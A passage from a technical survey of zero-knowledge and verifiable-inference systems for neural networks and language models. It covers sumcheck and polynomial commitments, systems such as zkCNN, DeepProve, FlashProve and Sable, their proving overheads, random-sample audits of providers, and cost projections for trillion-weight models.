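The prover's running time was the obstacle at first. A naive prover takes time at least proportional to S³, where S is the size of the circuit. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to S log S, and Thaler's 2013 paper removed the logarithm for circuits with regular wiring. His prover was 200 to 250 times faster than the earlier implementation and less than 10 times slower than a program that only evaluated the circuit. Neural networks have very regular wiring, so they suit the method well.

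### Polynomial commitments

The verifier still has to know that Ã(3, 5) is 12, but it can't compute this itself if A holds secret weights. Opening an entry in a Merkle tree of the weights doesn't help, because (3, 5) is not the position of a matrix entry, and Ã(3, 5) depends on all four entries.

A polynomial commitment solves this. The prover commits to Ã before it sees any challenge. Later it can give the value of Ã at any point the verifier chooses, with a short proof that the value matches the commitment. There are two main families, one built on elliptic curves and the other on hash functions.

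Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, use a multilinear version of KZG, a well-known elliptic-curve scheme. Points on the curve act as sealed numbers. Anyone can add them or multiply them by a known constant, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number inside. A setup procedure picks secret numbers s and t, publishes sealed values computed from them, and erases the originals. The commitment is the sealed value of Ã(s, t), which the prover gets as a weighted sum of the published points, with the weights of the model as coefficients. To show that Ã(3, 5) = 12, the prover uses the identity

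Ã(s, t) − 12 = 2·(s − 3) + 1·(t − 5).

The prover sends the multipliers 2 and 1 in sealed form, and the verifier tests the equation without unsealing anything. To find multipliers that balance the equation for a false value such as 13, the prover would need to know s and t. The scheme's weakness is that anyone who secretly kept s and t could prove false values. Hyrax, an elliptic-curve scheme used in several neural-network provers, avoids the secret setup.

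In the version that Liang, Li and colleagues use, an opening for a table of 2^m values takes 32 + 48m bytes, which is 1,472 bytes for a billion weights (m = 30). The published points take far more space, about 100 GB for a single table of that size.

Hash-based schemes encode the data with an error-correcting code. The prover puts the encoded data into a Merkle tree, and the verifier opens random positions to test whether the claimed value is consistent with them. Spot checks work because changing one value in the original data changes a large share of the encoded positions. But the proofs are larger. A path in a tree with 2^30 leaves takes 960 bytes, so 100 openings would need about 96 KB for the paths alone, unless the paths share hashes.

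Xia and colleagues note that elliptic-curve systems use large fields of about 256 bits, which are slower, and that a commitment is a sum over millions of curve points. Recent hash-based systems, including Sable, use fields of 31 to 64 bits, but hash-based commitments still take a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement of 463 seconds on a high-end server CPU to commit to a single polynomial with 2^28 coefficients and prove one of its values.

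A large enough quantum computer could recover the hidden numbers in an elliptic-curve scheme and use them to prove false values. No comparable attack on good hash functions is known, so hash-based schemes are probably the safer choice for a commitment that must stay trustworthy for decades. Switching is fairly easy in principle, because the same sumcheck prover can work with either kind of scheme.

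### Hiding the intermediate values

GKR on its own is sound but not zero-knowledge. In the example, the value 12 gives the verifier one linear equation in the four entries of A. Four proofs with different challenges would generally let the verifier solve for all four entries. The round polynomials leak similar information about each layer's values.

*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy. The prover adds a random polynomial to each sum to disguise the round messages. It also adds a term to each layer's extension that contains the factor z(1 − z) for every variable z. This factor is zero when z is 0 or 1, so the term masks the values at the verifier's random points without changing the layer's real values. The Fiat-Shamir transform then removes the interaction, but recent work has shown that this step is unsafe for some GKR circuits.

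### SafetyNets

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) appears to be the first system to apply these ideas to neural networks. It is built for customers who run a known model on an untrusted cloud server. It replaces ReLU with squaring, which is a polynomial and therefore fits into GKR directly. It also replaces max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each region of an image, with a sum. The proof does not cover the final softmax, which the customer computes locally from inputs the server sends.

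Squaring still needs its own sumcheck. If two neurons have the values 1 and 3, their extension is 1 + 2x, which gives 5 at x = 2. The squares 1 and 9 have the extension 1 + 8x, which gives 17 at the same point rather than 5² = 25. So the verifier can't square a claim about a layer's inputs to get a claim about its outputs.

On a four-layer speech network, generating the proof added 5% to the server's running time. The customer's check was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network, depending on the batch size, and the server and customer exchanged less than 8 KB for a batch of 2,048 inputs. Accuracy also stayed high, at 99.4% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

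No later system in this line of work comes close to a 5% overhead, but SafetyNets solved an easier problem. The customer knows the weights, so there is nothing to commit to or hide. Squaring also avoids the comparisons and rounding that make ReLU networks slow to prove. However, the values are never rescaled, so they grow very quickly from layer to layer. SafetyNets needed a 127-bit prime for two of its three tasks, even though the networks had only three or four layers.

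### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers rely on convolutions, in which a small grid of weights called a kernel slides across the image and produces a weighted sum at each position. A general circuit for this needs many gates with complicated wiring. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) instead uses the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which turns a convolution into an entry-by-entry product. It introduces a sumcheck for the FFT whose proving time grows linearly with the size of the data, more slowly than the time to compute the FFT itself.

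zkCNN also hides the weights and supports ReLU and max pooling. For a version of the classifier VGG16 with 15 million weights, it took 88.3 seconds to make a proof of 341 KB and 59.3 milliseconds to check it. Liu and colleagues put this at 1,264 times faster than earlier schemes. They also used zkCNN to prove the accuracy of a hidden model on 20 images. That part is on weaker ground, because as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out, they define security for single predictions but not for the accuracy proof.

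The FFT route wastes some work because the prover has to handle an FFT, a product and an inverse FFT, and must pad each kernel to the size of the image. A 3 × 3 kernel on a 32 × 32 image grows from 9 numbers to 1,024. In *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing*, Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2023) rearranged the convolution into an ordinary matrix product and applied Thaler's protocol. This made proving up to 5 times faster and proofs up to 10 times shorter.

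*VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) went further by treating all the channels of a layer together. Channels are the parallel images that a layer reads and writes, and every output channel depends on every input channel. In VerfCNN, the work of proving a convolution grows only with the total size of its inputs, outputs and weights. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels of 32 × 32 pixels and 3 × 3 kernels, that total is about 168,000 numbers. In zkCNN, the work grows with the product of the two channel counts and the image size, which is about 4.2 million for the same layer.

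VerfCNN proves a VGG-16 inference in 12.6 seconds, 6.7 times faster than zkCNN. Qu and colleagues say this is about 10 times as long as plain inference on a CPU, compared with more than 1,000 times for general-purpose proof systems. That implies the plain run took around 1.3 seconds. Optimised software or a GPU would probably be much faster, so the overhead relative to either would be much higher.

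VerfCNN may not be the fastest option either. Polyhedra, a company that develops proving software, advertises about 2.2 seconds per VGG-16 proof on one CPU core for its zkPyTorch compiler. Parallel hardware can also reduce proving time. Sanjaya and colleagues ran zkCNN on a 192-core machine, where it took 67 seconds. They then split the network into five parts and proved them at the same time, with neighbouring parts sharing a commitment to the values that pass between them. This cut the time to 20.6 seconds but increased the proof size from 345 KB to about 1 MB.

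All of these systems hide the weights, but the proofs for convolutional networks generally reveal the architecture, including the number of layers and the kernel sizes. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that hides the architecture too. When proving 64 VGG16 runs in a batch, it is 30% slower than the method by Balbás and colleagues but 2.3 times faster than zkCNN. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the same kind of privacy for arbitrary combinations of matrix operations by making a second proof that the first one is valid.

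The speedups for convolutions don't apply to other kinds of layer, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that non-linear layers can still dominate the total. For the ordinary matrix products in language models, systems such as zkLLM can use sumcheck much as Thaler described it, with lookup arguments for softmax and the other non-linear steps.

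## Systems that prove language-model inference

A language model runs once for every token it writes, and each run depends on the tokens before it. To prove that a reply was computed correctly, a provider has to cover all of these runs, along with the rule that picks a token from each set of scores. An image classifier runs only once per image, so a proof of one forward pass covers its whole answer.

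### What text generation adds

Attention gives every token three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies a token's query by the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into proportions with a softmax, and mixes the values in those proportions.

The number of attention scores grows quadratically with text length, so long texts are disproportionately slow to prove. Solberg timed Sable on Qwen2.5-32B and found that four texts of 4,096 tokens each took 253 seconds in total, while a single text of 16,384 tokens, the same combined length, took 398 seconds.

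The proof also has to cover the choice of each token. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the proof must show that no other token in the vocabulary scored higher. With random sampling, it must show that the provider used the random number correctly. Suppose the softmax gives "cat" 50%, "dog" 30% and "fish" 20%. "Cat" is then assigned the interval from 0 to 0.5, "dog" the interval from 0.5 to 0.8, and "fish" the interval from 0.8 to 1. If the seed produces 0.62, the next token is "dog", and the proof only has to show that 0.62 lies between 0.5 and 0.8. Sable works this way and derives its seed from a random number that the customer sends, so the provider can't search for a seed that gives the reply it wants. Sable also proves that the reply stopped where the stopping rule required.

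### Proving a whole reply at once

The obvious approach is to make one proof per generated token, each covering a forward pass over all the text so far. For a 500-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the first proof covers 500 tokens and the last covers 999. The 500 proofs together cover 374,750 token positions, although the conversation has only 1,000 tokens.

Ordinary serving software avoids this repetition by keeping the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, so it only has to do the computation for each new token. A proof could do the same, but it would also have to show that everything read from memory matches what was written there earlier. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as one between a circuit that grows with the square of the text's length and a computationally demanding model of memory inside the circuit.

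They prove that the finished text is correct instead of proving the procedure that wrote it. The prover runs the prompt and finished reply through the network in a single pass. Because the computation for each token doesn't depend on later tokens, the scores at each position are the same as when the model had seen only the text up to that point. If the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the reply is "Paris" followed by a full stop, the proof shows that "Paris" has the highest score after "is", and that the full stop has the highest score after "Paris". In the 500-token example, one pass over 999 positions replaces 500 passes totaling 374,750 positions, about 375 times as many.

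The method requires the single pass to give exactly the same numbers as the original token-by-token run. Integer arithmetic guarantees this, but floating-point arithmetic generally doesn't.

### From ZKML to DeepProve

The early systems proved only one forward pass, and did so slowly. According to Zhaohui Wang, ZKML, the Halo2 compiler from 2024, took about an hour on a CPU to prove a pass through a model the size of GPT-2 (the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights). zkLLM, also from 2024, used a GPU and handled far larger models. Xia and colleagues list its proving time as 803 seconds for a 2,048-token pass through a model with 13 billion weights, or about 0.39 seconds per token, with a proof under 200 kB.

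zkGPT (2025) cut the time for GPT-2 to 21.8 seconds on a CPU server. This sounds much faster than zkLLM, but Xia and colleagues infer from the matrix sizes that the input was only 32 tokens long. That works out to 0.68 seconds per token, for a model about a hundredth the size.

Accounts also differ on how much of the inference these two systems covered. Gailly and colleagues call zkGPT a partial proof of concept for a single token and say that zkLLM deals only with particular components, such as softmax. Solberg credits zkLLM with proving inference for models of up to 13 billion weights, but objects that both systems approximate the non-linear functions without specifying the exact integer model that the provider is supposed to serve.

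DeepProve (2026), by Gailly and colleagues at Lagrange Labs and several universities, proves every generated token of a reply. It reached 174 tokens per minute on GPT-2 and 86 on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with 270 million weights. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier work, and they raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines. On one machine, a 500-token reply from Gemma 3 270M would take nearly six minutes to prove, and commercial models are at least a hundred times larger.

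### NanoZK's separate layers

NanoZK, which Zhaohui Wang published in 2026, proves each layer separately instead of speeding up a single proof of the whole network. The provider runs the network once and commits to the numbers that pass between layers. For each layer, it then proves that the committed weights turn the committed input into the committed output. The verifier checks every proof and that each layer's output commitment is the next layer's input commitment. A cheater would have to prove a false statement about at least one layer or find two sets of numbers with the same commitment.

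The proofs don't depend on one another, so separate machines can make them at the same time. They are small, totaling about 83 KB for a 12-layer network, but proving each layer is slow. On a CPU, the attention part took 0.9 seconds at width 16 and 184 seconds at width 256. A complete layer took 94 seconds at width 128, and at width 256 the prover ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine.

Even the smallest GPT-2 is wider than that, so the figures for it are projections. Wang estimates 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, which gives about 14 minutes for 12 layers in sequence or about 2 minutes on 12 GPUs. These estimates assume that a GPU would speed up the main cryptographic operation by 15 to 30 times and that the layers would run in parallel without slowing each other down. On the CPU, parallel proving gave a speedup of only 2.66 times because the processes competed for the same cache.

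### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and researchers from EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 30 times as many as the largest model in zkLLM's tests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the prover and two verifiers are on GitHub under an open-source licence.

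FlashProve is a zkSNARK, so it hides the weights, and it uses hash-based commitments. According to Solberg, it uses a 64-bit field and proves an integer version of the model built from a third-party 4-bit release of the weights, with lookup tables for the non-linear steps.

The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and each customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment. Solberg gives the limit for one commitment as 688,127 batches of 24 requests, or about 16.5 million requests. One GPU would take about five years to reach that limit, or less than two days with a thousand GPUs. The limit probably exists because every proof opens some positions of the encoded weights, and the random values that mask them can protect only a limited number of openings.

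The proving itself starts after the customer already has the reply. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists three design choices that make it fast:

- **Active experts only.** Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain a large set of alternative sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. A token therefore uses about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights, and the prover's work depends on the smaller number.
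- **Batches.** The prover handles many finished requests at once, much as a server reads many prompts at once. A single 1,024-token request runs at 17.4 tokens per second and takes 59 seconds. A batch of 24 runs at 111 tokens per second and takes about 221 seconds. Batches of 64 reach 123 tokens per second but aren't reliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory.
- **Streaming.** At 4 bits each, 400 billion weights take about 200 GB, far more than one GPU can hold. The prover keeps them in the computer's main memory, of which it needs about 290 GB, and moves them through the GPU in layer-sized pieces.

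Each 1,024-token request gets its own 18.78 MB proof. Checking a proof without a GPU takes 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads or 21 seconds on a single thread. This is reasonable for an auditor but rather slow for someone chatting with a model on a phone.

To measure the overhead, Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running an 8-bit version of the same model on eight H100 GPUs. Pogorelec reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. *FlashProve-Next* describes the baseline as prefill, the stage in which a server reads a prompt. At 111 tokens per second for proving, the 72-fold figure implies that vLLM was reading about 8,000 tokens per second per GPU. Generating a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead relative to generation is probably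 lower.

### What a FlashProve proof covers

The 111 tokens per second include the prompt, so this is not the rate of verified output. According to Solberg, a proof under the default policy checks only one token, the greedy choice that follows the window. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes FlashProve's 58.8-second figure as the time to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt. In a batch of 24, about one token is checked every nine seconds.

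The proof treats the other tokens in the window as inputs, so it shows how the committed model continues the text but not that the model wrote it. If a provider supplied only a default proof for the last token of a 200-token reply, a cheaper model could have written the first 199. Checking all 200 tokens this way would take 200 proofs and about half an hour of GPU time, repeating work that whole-sequence proofs avoid.

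Solberg also describes an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion than greedy choice. Anthropic's stated aim is to prove that a committed model produced each response. Only the optional policy comes close to doing that in a single proof, and how much it proves depends on how loose the criterion is.

Requiring every token to be the greedy choice could reject honest replies, because the integer model and the 16-bit model sometimes disagree on the top token. The lower of the measured disagreement rates is 6.8%. At that rate, if a provider served the 16-bit model and the disagreements were independent, an honest 200-token reply would pass a strict check less than once in a million attempts. The rate may well be lower on the model's own replies than on the Wikipedia text used for the test, but it would have to be far lower for strict checking to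 work.

The alternative is to serve the integer model itself, as Sable requires, and accept any loss of quality.

FlashProve also limits the prompt and reply to a combined 1,024 tokens, which is less than two pages of English and too short for most work with documents or code. The proof doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use. If a provider cuts a reply short, the result passes as a naturally shorter reply. The developers proved the protocol's soundness in Lean, a proof-checking language, but this doesn't extend what the protocol proves.

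### Sable and Attestable

Sable covers more of the reply than FlashProve, including every generated token, random sampling and the stopping rule, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Its proofs are larger and are not zero-knowledge. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, the proof takes 92.5 seconds to generate, is 134.8 MiB in size and takes 19 seconds to check on one CPU core.

Attestable, a start-up that announced itself on 11 August 2026 with $20 million in funding, advertises proofs for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Xia and colleagues list a speed of 53 tokens per second on one H100 and a proof size of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB, which they mark as coming from a vendor's blog post. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company calls these alpha results and says that two limitations, a 16,000-token window and integer matrix products, are temporary. The figures are self-reported, though plausible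 next to Sable's and FlashProve's.

The speeds below follow from the reported times and token counts.

| System | Model | Weights used per token | Tokens per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13B model | 13 billion | 2.6 | A100 |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 270M | 0.27 billion | 1.4 | CPU |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 44 | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 53 | H100 |
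| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 16–17 billion | 111 | H100 |

Multiplying the speed by the number of weights used per token gives a rough measure of how much inference each system proves per second. The result is between 1,400 and 1,900 billion for Sable, Attestable and FlashProve, and 33 billion for zkLLM. The 2026 GPU systems are therefore roughly 40 to 60 times faster by this measure, though part of the gain comes from newer GPUs. The systems also differ in text length, security level and what they prove, so the smaller differences among the three newest don't mean much.

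Using a mixture of experts doesn't guarantee savings as large as FlashProve's. Sable took 84.7 seconds to prove inference on 4,096 tokens with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion weights per token, compared with 121.8 seconds with the dense Qwen3-32B. Solberg estimates that Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long per active weight and token on its mixture of experts as FlashProve does.

### FlashProve-Next and its tolerance

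The independent researcher Liang Song published *FlashProve-Next* in November 2026. It is a separate project, not a new version of Anthropic's system. It checks a random sample of blocks from the floating-point run and also has the provider commit to its hidden system prompt and sampling rule. The proof covers these and the model's hidden reasoning without revealing them. This suits commercial services well, because customers often see only part of the text that the model processed.

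Song argues against proving an integer version of a model that the provider serves in floating point. The two versions will sometimes disagree, and an honest provider then can't produce a proof. Whether a proof exists therefore depends on the hidden numbers inside the network, so each failure reveals a little about them.

The number of samples depends on the tolerance. If half of the computation is wrong, one random sample misses the problem with probability 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2^-105. A provider could keep changing its commitments and trying again, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts. This raises the total chance of missing the problem to 2^-41, just below the target of 2^-40. The system takes 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in all. For a tolerance of 10%, it needs 691 samples per pool, because 0.9^691 is also about 2^-105.

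If the random seed comes from outside, the provider has fewer chances to retry. Song also accepts a higher error of 2^-20 in this setting, which needs only 153 samples. The 450-second proof for Qwen3-0.6B used this easier setting, so the default would probably take at least twice as long. Song does not prove that this faster version of the prover is fully zero-knowledge.

The default threshold allows errors in just under half of the computation or of the generated tokens. Song defends it on the grounds that the usual ways of saving money cause far more errors. Sending a request to a cheaper model causes errors in nearly every block. Lowering the precision of all matrix products put blocks representing 68% of the computation outside the tolerance, and 100% under the system's stricter rule, which also counts errors in the surrounding blocks against a block. Generating 49% of the tokens with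 a cheaper model would require keeping both models loaded and would save less than half of the cost.

This is a reasonable defence against a provider that only wants to cut costs. It is weaker at detecting tampering, because an attacker may need to change only a few words.

Some cheats can also save more than half of the work. Each check starts from the recorded inputs of one block, so a provider could record zeros for all the earlier tokens at one layer. The later layers would then turn zeros into zeros, which is locally correct and takes almost no computation. Song estimates that doing this after layer 6 of an 80-layer model would skip about 70% of the work of processing the context, while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. Nobody has measured how this would affect the quality of the replies. Song considers the attack exotic and excludes it from the system's guarantees.

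### When the customer can have the weights

For open-weight models, a customer can avoid most of the computation that proving requires by sharing the work with the server. In Maverick, a system by Merbaum and colleagues, the server runs the whole model and streams the results of the matrix products to the customer. The customer's computer repeats the remaining steps, such as attention and normalization, and checks each product with a variant of Freivalds' check. Maverick was tested on Llama 4 but is otherwise unrelated to the Llama model of the same name.

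The ordinary check saves no work here. Each product is a matrix times a single vector, so combining the rows of the matrix at random takes as much work as computing the product. Merbaum and colleagues instead encode each weight matrix in advance with an error-correcting code, so the customer can catch a wrong number by testing only a few encoded positions. The encoding involves no secrets, so anyone can confirm it is correct.

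A laptop without a separate GPU generated 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from the 400-billion-weight Llama 4, and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU generated 24 to 33. Neither machine could run the model alone. The server did almost no extra work. Perplexity changed by at most 0.2%, because the customer's computer returns to floating point between the matrix products. The tests used a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, and a slower one would presumably reduce these speeds. The method can't replace FlashProve for closed models, because the encoded matrices would reveal the weights.

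## Where the proving cost goes and what frontier models would need

Proving an inference with FlashProve or Sable takes tens of times as long as running it on a server. Earlier systems took hundreds or thousands of times as long. Xia and colleagues trace this overhead to arithmetic, witness size, commitments and data movement.

A GPU runs a neural network mostly on its tensor cores, which multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. A prover needs exact arithmetic modulo a prime, which runs on the GPU's ordinary integer units. In a 256-bit field, each multiplication takes many smaller ones. The tensor cores were mostly idle during proving until 2026, when a system called TensorZKP used low-precision matrix products to do field arithmetic.

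The witness is large because a prover has to account for every intermediate value, whereas a server can discard most of them once the next layer has used them. For 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg's prover commits to about 600 billion intermediate values, roughly 18 times the number of weights. Committing to so many values is also slow.

This data doesn't all fit in GPU memory, so the prover has to either move it to main memory and back or recompute it. Sable mostly recomputes it. In an earlier version, rebuilding the witness at the end took 26% of the time for a 16,384-token proof.

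### Measurements of six provers

In November 2026, Xia and colleagues published timings of six provers, along with separate benchmarks of the seven basic operations on which provers spend most of their time. No single cost dominated. The largest one depended on the prover and on the length of the input, as these examples show. (Expander is a general-purpose prover from Polyhedra.)

| Prover and task | Largest cost | Share of proving time |
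|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments | 36% |
| zkLLM, 2,048 tokens | Computing the witness | 44% |
| VeriLoRA, 7B model, 64 tokens | Opening commitments | 47% |
| ZKTorch, one feed-forward block | Making commitments | 56% |
| Expander, one transformer block | Sumcheck | 80–85% |

VeriLoRA proves a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For a 7-billion-weight model, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at every input length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while opening the commitments to intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Opening the weight commitments therefore took about 0.18 seconds per token for the shortest input and 0.006 for the longest.

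Moving data took at most 8% of the time where Xia and colleagues could measure it, but some proofs failed because they ran out of memory. Proving a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-weight model took more memory than a 40 GB GPU has, but finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB one. DeepProve needed 260 GB of main memory for 1,024 tokens of a model with only 270 million weights, and its 7-billion-weight model failed in every configuration Xia and colleagues tried.

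They also tried to speed up zkLLM with four software changes, such as keeping intermediate values on the GPU instead of swapping them to disk. Some changes made proving faster and others made it slower, and the proving time for one layer fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

### Misleading overhead figures

An overhead figure is a ratio, and people often choose the denominator badly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate, which it credits to the TOPLOC paper, that zkLLM would need about 23 days of commitment and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer. The estimate takes the 986 seconds zkLLM needs to commit to a 13-billion-weight model and the 803 seconds it needs to prove a forward pass, and multiplies both by 2,000.

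The 803-second pass covers 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token, so a 2,000-token answer takes about 13 minutes to prove. The 18-day figure would make sense if every token needed its own full-length proof. The 23-day figure is wrong because the provider only has to commit to the model once.

Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Intelligence*, tested several proof systems on small networks. The paper reached the Cryptology ePrint Archive only in May 2026, so it can look newer than it is. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, it describes the overhead of proving as about 1000-fold but reports 0.008 seconds to run a network and 0.6 seconds to prove the run, which is a 75-fold difference.

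In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described proofs as "thousands of times slower than vanilla inference", citing systems such as zkLLM. Xia and colleagues found that a single zkLLM layer took 249 to 341 times as long to run as the same layer in ordinary PyTorch. The overhead in production would be higher, because a well-tuned server is faster than plain PyTorch.

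Even a careful measurement can support several different figures. Solberg's 92.5-second proof covers a sequence of 4,096 tokens, of which the model generated only the last 16:

- His own serving engine does the same work in 1.86 seconds, so the overhead is 50.
- SGLang, a widely used serving program, takes about 1.06 seconds with an 8-bit version of the model, which makes it about 90.
- SGLang reads a 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds. Against reading alone, the overhead is about 200.

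The last figure is the closest match for the 71 to 93 that *FlashProve-Next* gives for FlashProve, though the GPUs and models differ.

Longer replies make the ratio look much better, because proving time depends on the total length of the text and hardly at all on how much of it the model generated. SGLang generates a token in roughly 40 milliseconds when it serves one request at a time, so a 500-token reply would take about 20 seconds, and the ratio would fall below 5. Serving one request at a time is not a realistic baseline, though, because providers serve many together to make generation cheaper.

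A slow baseline also makes the overhead look smaller. Sable's overhead is only 17× for 4,096 tokens with the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, mainly because Solberg's engine generates text very slowly with that model. The overhead is 41× when compared with the time the engine takes to read the prompt.

### Comparing the systems

| System | Date | Weights used per token | Hardware | Seconds per token | Overhead (baseline) |
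|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion | A100 | 0.39 | 249–341 (one layer of a 7B model, PyTorch) |
| zkPyTorch | 2025 | 8 billion | One CPU core | 150 | – |
| ZKTorch | 2025 | 7 billion | CPU | 2,646 | – |
| zkGPT | 2025 | 0.12 billion | CPU server | 0.68 | – |
| DeepProve | 2026 | 0.27 billion | CPU server | 0.69–0.94 | 24–1,000 (as reported) |
| Attestable | Aug 2026 | 31 billion | H100 | 0.013–0.019 | – |
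| FlashProve | Nov 2026 | 16 billion | H100 | 0.009 | 71–93 (vLLM, reading prompts) |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | Nov 2026 | 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.015–0.024 | 41–50 (own engine), about 90 (SGLang) |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Nov 2026 | 3 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.011–0.021 | 17–21 (own engine) |

The best comparison is between Attestable and Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, because the models are almost the same size and the two developers used the same text lengths. On a single text of 16,384 tokens, Attestable reports 53 tokens per second and Sable reaches 41. On four texts of 4,096 tokens, the figures are 77 and 65. But the GPUs differ, and noze notes that Attestable has not named its proof system or published a security analysis, so the difference in speed is hard to interpret.

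DeepProve and zkGPT can be roughly compared because both ran small models on CPU servers, although zkGPT's figure rests on an inferred input length. DeepProve's speed has some outside support, since Xia and colleagues reached 57 tokens per minute at a setting for which Gailly and colleagues had reported 64. The single-core zkPyTorch figure is of little use for judging any GPU system. The overhead column shouldn't be used to compare systems, because nearly every row has a different baseline.

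### Proving a random sample of replies

A provider can choose to prove only some of its replies. If proving a reply takes 72 times as much compute as serving it, and the provider sets aside compute equal to 1% of what it uses for serving, it can prove one reply in 7,200, assuming the replies are of similar length.

Suppose that a cheaper model wrote 1% of the million replies. A randomly chosen reply comes from the promised model with probability 0.99, so all 139 do with probability 0.99^139, or about 25%, and the sample catches the provider with probability 75%. Raising this to 95% takes 299 proofs and about 2.2% of serving compute. With a 1000-fold overhead, 1% of compute would be enough for only ten proofs, which would catch the same provider less than 10% of the time.

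Sampling is much worse at catching rare substitutions. If the cheaper model wrote only 0.1% of the replies, 139 proofs would have a 13% chance of catching a substitution. A provider that used the cheaper model for only one customer would probably go undetected.

The verifier has to pick the sample after the replies are fixed. Otherwise, the provider could use the advertised model for the chosen replies and a cheaper one for the rest. For example, the provider could publish the Merkle root of its log each day, and the verifier could then draw random positions from the log. A missing proof must also count against the provider, or the provider could decline to prove the replies that came from the cheaper model.

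The calculation assumes that one proof covers a whole reply. FlashProve's default proof checks a single token, so FlashProve as it stands would achieve less than the calculation based on the 72-fold figure suggests. Sable does cover whole replies. At its 90-fold overhead, 1% of compute is enough for 111 proofs, which gives a 67% chance of detection. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, based on a GPU price of $2.50 per hour, so 111 of them would cost about $7.

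### A trillion weights and a long context

Solberg's timings make it possible to separate the cost of attention from the rest. His single text of 16,384 tokens has four times as many attention scores as his four texts of 4,096 tokens and takes 144 seconds longer to prove. If the extra three-quarters of the scores account for those 144 seconds, all of them account for about 193 of the 398 seconds. The remaining 205 seconds should grow in proportion to length, while the cost of the scores grows with its square. For the same model on the same GPU, this gives:

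| Length in tokens | Attention scores | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 193 seconds | 205 seconds |
| 131,072 | 3.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1,048,576 | 9 days | 3.6 hours |

This extrapolation is crude, but it is fairly safe to conclude that attention is the main problem at the context lengths frontier models accept. A model in which each token attends to only part of the earlier text would have fewer scores to prove. The overhead doesn't necessarily grow with length, because attention also slows down ordinary serving. In Solberg's tests, the overhead fell from 50 at 4,096 tokens to 41 at 16,384.

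The number of attention scores depends on how many layers and heads a model has, not directly on its number of weights. Most of the other work grows with the number of weights used per token. FlashProve takes about 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight in use. At that rate, a trillion-weight mixture of experts that used 50 billion weights per token would take about an hour for 131,072 tokens, excluding attention. If it had as many layers and heads as Qwen2.5-32B, attention would bring the total to around 4.5 GPU-hours, or $11 at Solberg's price. A dense model with a trillion weights would take 20 hours, also excluding attention.

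Unused experts still add to the proving work, because the proof has to refer to a commitment that covers them. Solberg gives this as one reason Sable is slow on its mixture of experts. Batching helps, since proving four sequences on that model took only 2.15 times as long as proving one. The initial commitment also grows with the total number of weights. FlashProve's 39 minutes for 400 billion weights would become a little over an hour and a half for a trillion. Solberg puts its main memory requirement at about 260 GB, which would rise to perhaps 650 GB.

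Sable could not run the longer proofs in the table today. In Solberg's tests, a proof over 32,768 tokens needed more than the 96 GB of memory on his GPU. Processing fewer layers at a time doesn't help, because a single layer determines peak memory use. The prover would have to divide each layer's attention into smaller pieces or spread it over several GPUs. DeepProve already spreads its proofs over several machines to reduce the memory each one needs, though only for small models.

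### What better hardware could gain

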